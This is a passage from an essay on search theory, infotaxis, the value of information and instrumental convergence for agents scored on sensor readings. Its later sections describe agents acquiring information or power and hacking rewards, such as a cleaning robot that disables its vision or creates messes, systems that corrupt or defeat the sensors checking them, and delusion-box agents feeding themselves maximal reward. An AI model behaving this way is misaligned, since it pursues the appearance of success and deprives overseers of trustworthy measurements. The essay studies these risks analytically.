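| 2 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.663 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 2.42 | 1.58 | 0.876 | 0.687 | 0.865 |

A searcher who can make only a little effort should ignore a place that has a 30% chance of holding the target. With four units of effort, ignoring that place is a bad mistake, and splitting the effort evenly is almost as good as the best split.

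If an agent scores one point when its detector goes off, its expected score is the detection probability in the table. Koopman's problem therefore has a sensor-defined objective, and its solution specifies exactly how much search effort such an agent should put into places it has not seen.

Where to look also depends on how well the sensor works in each place. Hong works out a case with two equally likely places, in which each unit of effort counts double in the second. The searcher should start in the second place. But once total effort passes about 1.39, the best plan has put more of it into the first, because the sensor takes longer to detect the target there.

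All this depends on the exponential formula. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) judged it fairly realistic in many military applications but saw drawbacks in others. It fails, for instance, when misses are not independent. If a pillar hides the target from a fixed camera, the hundredth look is no better than the first. Hong states the rule for any sensor with steadily diminishing returns. The searcher then equalises *p*ᵢ times the slope of the detection curve.

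The detection probability is also only as accurate as the beliefs used to calculate it. Hong distinguishes this subjective probability from the true one, which depends on where the target actually is. With two units of effort in the example, the searcher expects to succeed with probability 0.663. The true probability is 0.759 if the target is in the first place and 0.438 if it is in the second. Hong shows that a different plan can have a higher true probability of detection than the optimal one at every moment. But no searcher can aim for the plan with the highest true probability, because that plan puts all its effort where the target is, and the searcher doesn't know where that is.

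### Finding a target or knowing where it is

One might expect the best way to find a target to be the best way to learn where it is. In 1961 Mela published a counterexample, which Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, re-examines. The target is in one of two cells with equal probability, and a look at the right cell finds it half the time. The searcher has two looks. Information here means the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. (Pierce uses natural logarithms, so the uncertainty at the start is 0.693.)

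| | One look in each cell | Both looks in one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Expected information | 0.347 | 0.380 |
| Probability of naming the right cell afterwards | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The first two rows are Mela's figures, and the last follows from the same set-up. If one look in each cell finds nothing, the two cells are equally likely again. If two looks in the same cell find nothing, the searcher can infer that the target is in the other cell with probability 0.8, without ever having detected it.

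So an agent that scores when its detector goes off should look once in each cell, while an agent that scores for naming the right cell should look at one cell twice. Their searches differ, even with the same sensor in the same world, because the first agent needs the reading itself and the second needs only what the reading implies.

Barker later proved that, with the exponential formula, the split that maximises the chance of detection also maximises the searcher's uncertainty if the search fails. This seemed to contradict Mela, but Pierce explains that Barker's result concerns the entropy after a failure, while Mela's concerns the average entropy over success and failure. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, a searcher that has found nothing after two units of effort in the best split considers the two places equally likely. If it had put both units into the first place, a failure would leave it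 76% sure of the second, but it would fail more often.

Pierce also found that Mela's conflict mostly disappears outside very small searches. For a broad middle range of total effort, which includes many practical cases, the split that is best for detection also yields the most information. With very large efforts, the most informative policy is the one that is best for stating where the target is when the search ends.

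### Infotaxis

Search theory in this form assumes that the searcher can move effort freely between places and gets no clues until it finds the target. A moth following a scent has to fly from one place to the next, and it gets clues on the way. In still air it could keep moving to where the scent is stronger, but turbulence breaks the scent into scattered patches. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, note that tens of metres from a source, an insect may go tens of seconds without detecting anything.

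In 2007 Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed a strategy for searching without gradients, which they called infotaxis. The agent keeps a belief about where the source is, expressed as a probability *p*(*x*) for each cell *x* of a grid. The entropy of that belief is

*H* = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

which is zero when the agent is certain and log₂ *N* when *N* cells are equally likely. For each possible move, the agent works out what it might sense next, how likely each reading is and what the entropy would be after it. It then makes the move with the lowest expected entropy. The idea is that scent arrives more often near the source, so following the fastest flow of information should lead there.

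Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, tested infotaxis on simulated windless grids of one to four dimensions. Infotaxis failed to find the source in fewer than 0.1% of searches in almost every setting. Simpler rules, such as making the move most likely to find the source on the next step, typically failed in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%.

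But infotaxis was not optimal. Loisy and Eloy used deep reinforcement learning to train policies that they believe are close to the best possible. These reached the source in 20% to 50% less time than infotaxis in one dimension and roughly 5% to 15% less in two. Infotaxis can also fail outright when the scent is strong and the area small, because the agent can pinpoint the source from a distance. Its entropy is then zero, so no move can reduce it further, and its rule gives it no reason to go to the source.

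The agent in Good's theorem never has this problem, because it values information only for what it adds to the score. Once it knows where the source is, further information is worth nothing and it goes there. Planning further ahead does not fix infotaxis. When Loisy and Eloy let the agent add up the information it would gain over several steps, search time fell by 40% in the smallest one-dimensional case, but in one two-dimensional case planning five steps ahead did worse than planning one.

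What did help was to include distance. Loisy and Eloy's "space-aware infotaxis" estimates the remaining search time as

*D* + 2^(*H*−1) − ½,

where *D* is the expected distance to the source. A belief with entropy *H* is about as uncertain as an even spread over 2^*H* cells, and checking those one at a time takes (2^*H* − 1)/2 steps on average. The agent minimises the expected logarithm of this estimate. In the cases that Loisy and Eloy compared, it came very close to the trained policies.

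Loisy and Eloy use the shape of the value function to explain why plain infotaxis does as well as it does. In Good's theorem, each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief, and *V* is the upper edge of all those lines, so it dips in the middle, where the agent is uncertain. The optimal remaining search time has the opposite shape and is lowest where the agent is close to certain. Reducing entropy therefore tends to move the agent towards beliefs with less search time remaining, even though entropy and remaining time are not proportional.

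Heinonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a steady wind and the agent starting 49 steps from the source. They also tested what happens when the agent's model of the turbulence is wrong. Each figure is the average number of extra steps compared with the shortest route.

| Policy | Model correct | Air more turbulent than the model | Air less turbulent than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 39.1 | 349.1 | 91.2 |
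| Space-aware infotaxis | 43.8 | 179.4 | 79.6 |
| Infotaxis | 75.5 | 174.5 | 120.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.0 | 262.1 | 105.2 |
| Planning as if the state will be known after one step | 97.9 | 1,852.1 | 231.4 |

With a correct model, infotaxis wastes nearly twice as many steps as the near-optimal policy. When the air is more turbulent than the agent believes, infotaxis wastes half as many steps as that policy. The near-optimal policy gathers only as much information as it would need if its model were correct, which is too little when the model is wrong. In this one test, collecting more information than seemed worthwhile protected the agent against errors in its model. The shortcut in the last row, which kept an agent at home in the two-room example, does worst in every column.

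Other designs set the balance explicitly. *Olfactory pursuit* (2026) extends infotaxis to a moving source and mixes it with direct pursuit, using the weight that gives the shortest average capture time in simulation. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, consider agents whose only objective is information, such as a system that selects cameras to track people in a shopping mall. Calculating entropy takes a lot of computation, so they give the agent one point for each correct prediction instead. They prove that the expected prediction reward, after a constant shift, differs from negative entropy by at most ln(*e* + *n* − 1) − 1, where *n* is the number of possible answers. This bound is 0.31 when there are two possible answers. Checking the predictions requires labelled data about where people were,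 so the reward depends on more than the camera readings.

### A prior that keeps the agent from looking

The value of information depends on what the agent already believes, so a bad enough prior can make looking seem pointless or dangerous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can happen even to AIXI, which gives some weight to every computable environment.

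Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy π, such as never leaving the room, and an ordinary prior ξ. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it zero reward forever, which they call "hell". The new prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

While the agent follows π, the two parts predict exactly the same readings, so ν's share of the agent's belief stays at 1/(1 + *ε*) however long the agent lives. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, departing from π is worth at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), because the agent expects to get nothing after departing if ν is true. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects it to earn more than *ε*.

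If *ε* = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that leaving the room leads to hell, and it values leaving at 0.09 or less. If its current room gives a flash on one step in five, staying is worth 0.2, so the agent stays, even if the room next door would give it 0.8. Leike and Hutter call this belief about leaving the dogmatic prior. The agent would leave only if it expected its present policy to yield almost no reward.

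None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes that looking does not itself reduce expected reward. The agent can test its belief only by leaving, and it believes that leaving will probably destroy its future rewards. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, as Leike and Hutter point out, but in general it does not learn the consequences of actions it never tries.

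A wrong prior does much less harm to the searcher in Koopman's problem than the dogmatic prior does to its agent, whose experience at home never makes the next room look safer. Hong proves that as effort grows without limit, the optimal plan's probability of success approaches one, provided the sensor would eventually find the target when searching the right place and the prior does not exclude the target's true location. A searcher that gives the second of two places one chance in a thousand will still start searching it after spending 6.9 units of effort on the first. The wrong prior only delays the searcher, because looking in an empty place does no lasting harm and every failure makes the neglected place more likely.

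Leike and Hutter's result shows that giving every possibility some weight is not enough to guarantee exploration. They chose the prior to produce this result, so a typical prior might not have the same effect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring isn't expected to increase its reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a whole hypothesis about its environment and acts on it for a while. With *ε* = 0.1, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary part of the prior, so the agent would eventually try the door, and if ν were true, it would never earn another point.

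## Is seeking information useful for almost any goal?

Every agent discussed so far has had a stated objective, such as counting flashes or finding a target. If we know only that an agent has some objective and is good at pursuing it, we can still try to predict what it will do, because some means are useful for many goals. For example, a machine has to keep running whether its job is to count flashes or to win at chess. Alignment researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. If information is one of these widely useful means, most agents will look for things they cannot yet observe, whatever readings they are scored on.

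Omohundro (2008) gives an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. By "drives" he means tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. He begins with the drives of goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and to improve themselves. Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk* that a better algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals does damage for just as long. The system therefore has good reason to understand itself in detail before it modifies anything.

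In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends this to the outside world. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. He argues that such systems will acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. They will also explore, because a system that finds resources early can use them for longer and keep others from getting them.

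Omohundro proposes that a system will divide its resources among its parts so that a little more would increase expected utility by the same amount in any part. He applies this to the hardware for the system's "sense organs", so he does not expect it to put everything into sensing. Koopman's searcher divides its effort between hiding places by the same rule.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the general thesis more carefully. An instrumental value is convergent if achieving it would make the agent's goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so helps with many of their goals.

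Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement. He argues that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and that agents will value many kinds of information for similar reasons. But he spends more space on the exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. Learning takes time and storage. Some agents may have a final goal of remaining ignorant of something, and others may do better in negotiations if they are known not to know something. His example of an animal that stops needing to think is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

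Bostrom's discussion of resources bears more directly on sensor-defined objectives. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from far outside, because it could use them to build defences and to compute better ways of using the region. Similarly, for an agent scored on a single camera, things the camera never shows can protect or improve what it does show. However, Bostrom's argument depends on expansion taking little effort. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology or whose competitors have already taken the accessible resources.

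### Why information is a stronger candidate than most

Some goals make the usual convergent means useless. An agent whose only goal is to switch itself off has no reason to preserve itself or save money. But if it faces a panel of unlabelled switches, it has a reason to find out what they do. In general, an agent needs information to work out which other means, such as money or a longer life, would help it.

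Gathering information is also less likely than other means to close off options. Spending fuel on a journey leaves less for other uses, while reading a gauge already in view uses almost nothing. An agent can ignore what it has learned, so Good's theorem about free information holds whatever the agent wants, as long as looking doesn't itself change the payoffs.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, turns this into a formal result about agents with unknown goals. Tarsney represents a situation as a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at the rest, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice point. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. The important feature of a position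 in the tree is the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about from there.

The agent maximises expected utility, but nobody knows its utility function. Tarsney therefore treats the function as a random draw that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function, so the draw favours no outcome in advance.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of being drawn.
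- The chance of drawing a function that gives every outcome the same utility is zero, because an agent with such a function would have no goals.

He defines a random agent as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn this way. It picks at random between equally good options.

Suppose some relation, such as "gives more power than", ranks one position above another. Tarsney calls the relation weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each comparison must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

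He then compares four ways of defining power:

| Definition | Position A gives more power than B when | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and at least one more | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's, so A extends the agent's options in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
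| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |

When A includes every lottery in B, no agent can do better by choosing B. For any extra lottery in A, some utility functions rate it above everything in B. A randomly drawn utility function has some chance of being one of these or a slight variation on one, so A is the more likely choice overall.

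To apply this to information, Tarsney compares an agent that acts immediately with one that receives a free signal and then acts. The informed agent can still get any lottery the other agent can by ignoring the signal, so the signal can add lotteries but never remove any. A random agent is therefore at least as likely to accept the signal as to decline it, and more likely if the signal adds any lotteries.

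In an example of my own, in the style of Tarsney's, a coin lies under a cup, and the agent has a left and a right button.

Suppose a fair coin is hidden under a cup. If it shows heads, the left button lights a lamp, and if it shows tails, the right button does. The agent may lift the cup without penalty before pressing a button. If it doesn't look, the lamp lights with probability 0.5 whichever button it presses. If it looks, it can make that probability anything from 0 to 1, including 0.5. An agent will therefore look whether it wants the lamp lit or dark.

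Tarsney says the result for information requires "a bit of idealization", since real information is almost never free. He considers the parallel argument for money, energy and computing power more tenuous because it also assumes that these resources help with any goal.

### When the goal has to be known

Inclusion and interiority are hard to satisfy, because most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. A measure of power that ranked every pair of positions would be more useful, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what random agents prefer, even in the weak sense.

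His counterexample works for any number of outcomes, but four are enough to illustrate it. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent, which gives utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three, gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and only 5/6 from raising the probability of a good one. A hard-to-please agent, which gives utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others, gets 1/3 from eliminating a bad outcome and 1/2 from raising the probability of the good one.

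The agent will probably choose elimination if its utility function probably resembles the easy-to-please one, and will probably choose to raise an outcome if hard-to-please functions are more likely. Both ways of drawing the utility function can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions, so we can't predict the choice when we don't know the goal.

Looking for free is always ranked at least as high as not looking, whatever the agent's goal. But an agent that must burn fuel to look, or can look in only one of two places, gives something up whichever option it chooses, so there may be no ranking of its options that holds for every goal. Blackwell's ranking of signals likewise leaves some pairs of signals unranked.

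Tarsney finds that power is more predictive in one case, when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power, convergence may be much less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

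### Goals over readings

In the lamp example, the agent ranks only final outcomes, so what it sees under the cup does not affect its score. A sensor-defined objective can rank the whole sequence of readings, including the view under the cup. An agent that looks then reads heads or tails first, while an agent that doesn't look reads a blank. No sequence is possible both with and without looking, so the sequences available after looking no longer include those available without it.

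Permuted inclusion still holds. Not looking gives an even chance of "blank, lit" and "blank, dark". Looking can give an even chance of "heads, lit" and "tails, lit", which is the same lottery with the outcomes relabelled, and it also offers other combinations. Tarsney's result therefore implies that a random agent is at least as likely to look as not. If each sequence gets an independent utility spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of looking is 11/15, or 73%. The other 27% of agents don't look because they value the blank sequences highly enough.

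How much an agent's goal covers also affects whether the agent keeps control of its sensors. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and makes ten presses. On the first press, left switches a screen off for good and right leaves it on. On each of the nine later presses, left turns a working screen red and right turns it blue. The table gives the probabilities for both examples, again with an independent utility for each thing the goal ranks.

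| What the goal ranks | Keeps the screen on | Lifts the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of the screen or lamp | 67% | 100% |
| Sequence of readings | 99.8% | 73% |
| Sequence of readings and actions | 50% | 59% |

If the goal ranks only sequences of readings, switching the screen off leaves one possible sequence, and keeping it on leaves 2⁹ = 512. The agent's favourite sequence is equally likely to be any of the 513, so the probability that it requires the screen to be on is 512/513. Keeping the screen on loses this advantage when the goal also ranks actions, because the agent can press the buttons in 512 different orders even with the screen off, and each order counts as a different outcome.

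Even then, information gives the agent a small advantage. An agent that has looked under the cup can choose a button separately for heads and for tails, which gives it four possible plans, while an agent that hasn't looked must choose the same button for both and has only two.

That advantage depends on how we sample the utility functions. As with Dewey's observation-utility maximisers, any behaviour maximises some function of actions and readings, even if the agent never looks at anything. An agent that never lifts the cup could also be maximising a function of readings alone, one that scores blank readings highest.

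For goals about states of the world, the result depends on what the agent can change and what counts as part of the state. The screen can end up off, red or blue, and the last two require keeping it on. Suppose switching it off also lets the agent into a dark workshop, where it can leave a machine in any of ten settings that its sensor never shows. An agent that ranks final states then switches the screen off with probability 10/12, or 83%. An agent that ranks sequences of readings keeps it on as often as before, because the machine doesn't affect its readings.

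A random ranking of 513 sequences is also very unlike the objectives that engineers write. If the score adds a fixed value for each colour shown, the agent keeps the screen on unless a blank screen has a higher value than both red and blue. With random values, a blank screen ranks highest a third of the time, so the agent keeps the screen on in 67% of cases rather than 99.8%. If Alexander's blue-minimising robot were redesigned to optimise its readings, a blank screen would meet its objective.

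What an agent needs to know also depends on its goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose objective is to maximize an internal register of games won. A program that just increments the register would satisfy this objective, so information about the register is valuable to the robot and chess books are of little use. A robot whose objective was to win actual games would also have reason to seek information, but knowing only that both robots have such a reason is not enough to predict what either would look for.

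### What the critics' objections reach

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by giving an agent randomly selected desires. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality creates some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's present desires. Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

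Random desires can produce a bias against leaving outcomes to chance. Suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, with all four utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The toss is worth the average of two utilities, which is less likely to be very high than a single utility. The toss is the best option 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome.

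This bias seems to favour information. An agent can avoid leaving the lamp to chance by looking before it presses a button. But when the agent is scored on every reading, looking also adds some chance, because the agent can't control whether it sees heads or tails.

Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he argues that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is valuable by definition. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but not empty, because they imply that agents will sometimes accept costs or risks to gain power. Gallow's objection partly applies to the case for information too, since Good's theorem assumes that the information is free. But a signal is not useful by definition. The proof that it cannot hurt needs assumptions about the agent and its situation,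 and the example of the glare-filled corridors showed what happens when one of them fails.

According to Tarsney, David Thorstad criticises formal arguments for power-seeking in the reinforcement learning literature. Thorstad argues that they don't establish their conclusions or strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney also sees limits in these theorems. They assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or has been trained to, and they assume a lot about its environment. One of them, for example, divides the world into regions with fixed rules for how resources in each region produce more.

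Good's theorem doesn't need such assumptions, so this criticism doesn't undermine the basic case for seeking information. But Thorstad's doubt about catastrophe applies to seeking information at least as strongly as to seeking power. It takes a long further argument to show that an agent that reads a gauge would endanger anyone.

The strongest objection to both arguments is that designers do not choose goals at random. Tarsney says explicitly that he has not argued that real agents' goals will resemble random draws. An agent might also have preferences about its own actions, such as an aversion to reading private messages. If such an aversion can be strong enough, we cannot be certain that an agent will look, even when looking would not interfere with its other goals. Tarsney thinks that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who doesn't know an agent's goals has no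 more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. But a designer who trains an agent to respect privacy does have a reason to expect an aversion.

Tarsney also points to Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about instrumental convergence arguments in general. One general difficulty is that "promoting a goal" can mean different things. In the two-room example with ten steps and a one-in-five chance that the hidden room is rich, going to look raises the expected score from 2.0 to 2.24. But four times in five the room is empty, and the agent can then expect only 1.2. Going to look therefore promotes the goal if that means raising the expected score, but not if it means probably scoring higher than the agent otherwise would. Bostrom's definition is in terms of the chances of a goal being realised, so it fits a running score less well than a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't.

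### Useful, worth paying for, worth controlling

Even if information is useful for almost any goal, an agent may not give up much to get it. In the lamp example, an agent that ranks only how the lamp ends up gains half the difference between its utilities for "lit" and "dark" by looking. With random utilities between 0 and 1, every such agent looks if lifting the cup doesn't reduce its utility. If lifting the cup reduces utility by 0.1, 64% of them look. This falls to 25% for a reduction of 0.25, and to none for a reduction of 0.5.

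How much risk an agent will accept to get information also depends on its goal. Suppose that lifting the cup might destroy the agent, which it values at 0. If "lit" is worth 1 and "dark" is worth 0, the agent will accept any risk below 50%. If they are worth 0.6 and 0.5, it will accept a risk of only up to about 8%. Tarsney proves that when one position gives more power than another in the sense of interiority, every agent with preferences will run some risk to reach it, but the proof does not establish how much.

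An agent may make an effort to learn something without wanting to control it. Suppose an agent wants a lamp lit, and the lamp lights only if the agent presses the button that matches a hidden coin (left for heads, right for tails). With both buttons available, the agent looks at the coin, presses the matching button and leaves the coin as it was. If the right button is removed and the agent can turn the coin over, it looks, turns the coin only if it shows tails, and presses left. If it also has a magnet that leaves the coin heads up whichever way it was lying, it uses the magnet and presses left without looking. The objective is the same in all three cases, and the lamp always lights. Whether the agent looks at the coin, changes it or does both depends on which actions are available.

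Control is also more likely than information to bring agents into conflict. Two agents can both look under the cup without getting in each other's way. But if they can only turn the coin, and one wants the lamp lit while the other wants it dark, one of them must lose. Power is not always scarce, though. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others.

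## When does the agent look away or change the reading instead?

An agent can turn over a hidden coin to get a better reading later. It can sometimes get the same reading by altering the sensor, or avoid a bad reading by not looking. Its choice depends on how the score counts sensor readings and on who controls where the sensor points.

### Four boxes and three scores

As another illustration, suppose a robot faces four closed boxes, each of which holds a red ball with probability 1/2. The robot has six steps. Opening a box takes one step, and tipping its contents down a chute takes another. Covering the camera lens takes no time. The robot behaves differently under each of three ways of scoring it.

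The collector gains a point for each ball its camera registers, and nobody else will open the boxes. It opens all four and expects 2 points.

The avoider loses a point for each ball its camera registers, and after the sixth step a person opens every box in front of it. It covers its lens and loses no points. Clearing the boxes first with the lens open wouldn't help, because it would lose the same point for each ball it found.

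The inspected robot loses points only for balls that a second camera detects. That camera is on the wall, out of the robot's reach, and records the person opening the boxes at the end. Covering its own lens does not improve the robot's score, so it opens boxes and tips out the balls it finds. It removes every ball if there are two or fewer. With three or four, it usually runs out of time with one ball left, and its average loss is 0.25.

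| | Wait with lens covered | Search with lens open | Empty boxes with lens covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoider | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Inspected robot | −2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The last column is for a robot that works blind. It spends two steps on every box, including the empty ones, so it gets through only three boxes. Looking is therefore worth a quarter of a point to the inspected robot. If balls seen by its own camera also counted against it (with each ball counting once), it would do better to work blind and remove balls without ever seeing one, losing 0.5 points instead of 2.

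The expected score in all three cases has the form

*g* · Σᵢ *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

where *g* is the number of points per target registered, *r*ᵢ is the probability that the scoring sensor samples place *i*, and *e*ᵢ is the probability that a target is there when it does. If *g* is positive, the agent gains by raising either factor. An agent that controls *r* goes looking. If someone else has fixed *r*, it has no reason to look for targets, but it does have a reason to add some.

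If *g* is negative, the agent needs only one factor in each product to be zero. An agent that controls *r* sets it to zero, and the number of targets then makes no difference. If someone else controls *r*, the agent can only lower *e*, and it usually has to find the targets to do that efficiently. So the behaviour depends on the sign of the score per target and on who controls the sampling. Calling the score a reward doesn't change its sign, because a point for every box that shows no ball is, apart from a constant, the same objective as a penalty for every ball.

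### The cleaning robot

The best-known example of looking away is the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its vision, cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could tell it about new kinds of mess. If they reward it for cleaning up messes, it may make more of them. The first robot is an avoider that controls its own sampling, and the second is a collector that can raise *e*. The blue-minimising robot is also an avoider if it lasers its own camera, as one of Alexander's readers suggested.

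Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to partially observed goals. The robot can't check directly that the office is clean, so designers tend to reward what it perceives. A function of the robot's history could replace the true objective, but they note that it is often too complicated to use. They explain that capping the reward doesn't help either, because a cap limits strategies with improbable, enormous payoffs, while a robot that shuts its eyes gets only the score it would have received for a clean office. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task as an example of reward hacking, and advises engineers to log the real measures of the task separately from the reward.

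An agent that can either do the task or corrupt the measurement will choose whichever has the higher expected score. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes this risk. Suppose designers train a model to predict sensor readings and then search for actions with good predicted readings. The search will accept both actions that achieve the goal and actions that corrupt the sensors, and it will tend to find the corrupting actions if they are easier.

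ARC compares this with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Carmichael numbers are so rare that a randomly chosen number that passes is almost certainly prime. But if someone searches for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among composites, they may well find a Carmichael number. In the same way, good readings may nearly always come from good outcomes until something starts choosing actions because they produce good readings.

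Designers can make tampering harder by adding sensors. The Arbital article considers a second signal that reports interference with the first, but argues that an agent whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with the second too. ARC worries that repeatedly making tampering harder could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly, once they can defeat all the sensors at once.

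### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse the extreme case, in which the agent has complete control over its own readings. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between it and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces a reading *o*ᵉ, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ),

where *d* is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At the start *d* passes every reading through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider one as probable as the argument requires.

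They compare four agents built on AIXI, which differ in what they score and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What raises its score | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each reading | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Readings that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those readings |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next reading | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
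| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *P* be the probability it gives to there being a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since it yields a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

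*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

With *r̄* = 0.6, the required probability is 0.71. An agent that is already doing better than this has to be more certain of the box.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because its score halves with each step of delay. If three readings are enough to show the goal achieved, and achieving it in the inner environment takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns how the inner environment behaves. It makes fewer mistakes learning that it has a box, and once it is confident of that, it can write the sequence it will have to predict.

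The knowledge-seeking agent scores −*ρ*(*h*), where *ρ*(*h*) is the total prior weight of all the environments consistent with its history *h*. Suppose there are eight equally likely environments, each containing a box through which the agent can feed itself observations, and each look at the inner environment rules out half of those that remain. After three looks, *ρ*(*h*) has fallen from 1 to 1/8. If the agent instead feeds itself a sequence through the box, that sequence is consistent with all eight environments, so it rules none of them out and *ρ*(*h*) stays at 1.

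The prediction-seeking agent uses the box and the other agent doesn't because their objectives have opposite signs. The prediction-seeking agent gains from readings it expects, while the other gains from readings it doesn't. An agent that has chosen the box's output expects the readings the box supplies, so the box helps only the prediction-seeking agent. The agents' model of the world doesn't explain the difference, since both use the same *ρ* to make predictions.

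Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems. Their argument about knowledge-seeking concerns an ideal version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and it excludes constant use of the box, not an occasional try. Nor would the result be much use to someone who wanted apricots on a plate. A knowledge-seeking agent wants to know about the apricots, which is a different thing from providing them. (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours scoring the agent's model of the world instead, which needs an accurate model.)

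### The dark room

According to the free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, every self-organising system, including every living thing, acts to minimise the surprise of its sensory readings, where the surprise of a reading *o* is −ln *p*(*o*). One objection is that a dark, silent room produces the same reading all day, so an agent that minimises surprise should find one and stay there. If the agent expects darkness with probability 0.99, each dark reading has a surprise of 0.01, compared with 1.39 for each reading in a lit room with four equally likely scenes. Staying in the dark room is a milder form of what the prediction-seeking agent does with its box.

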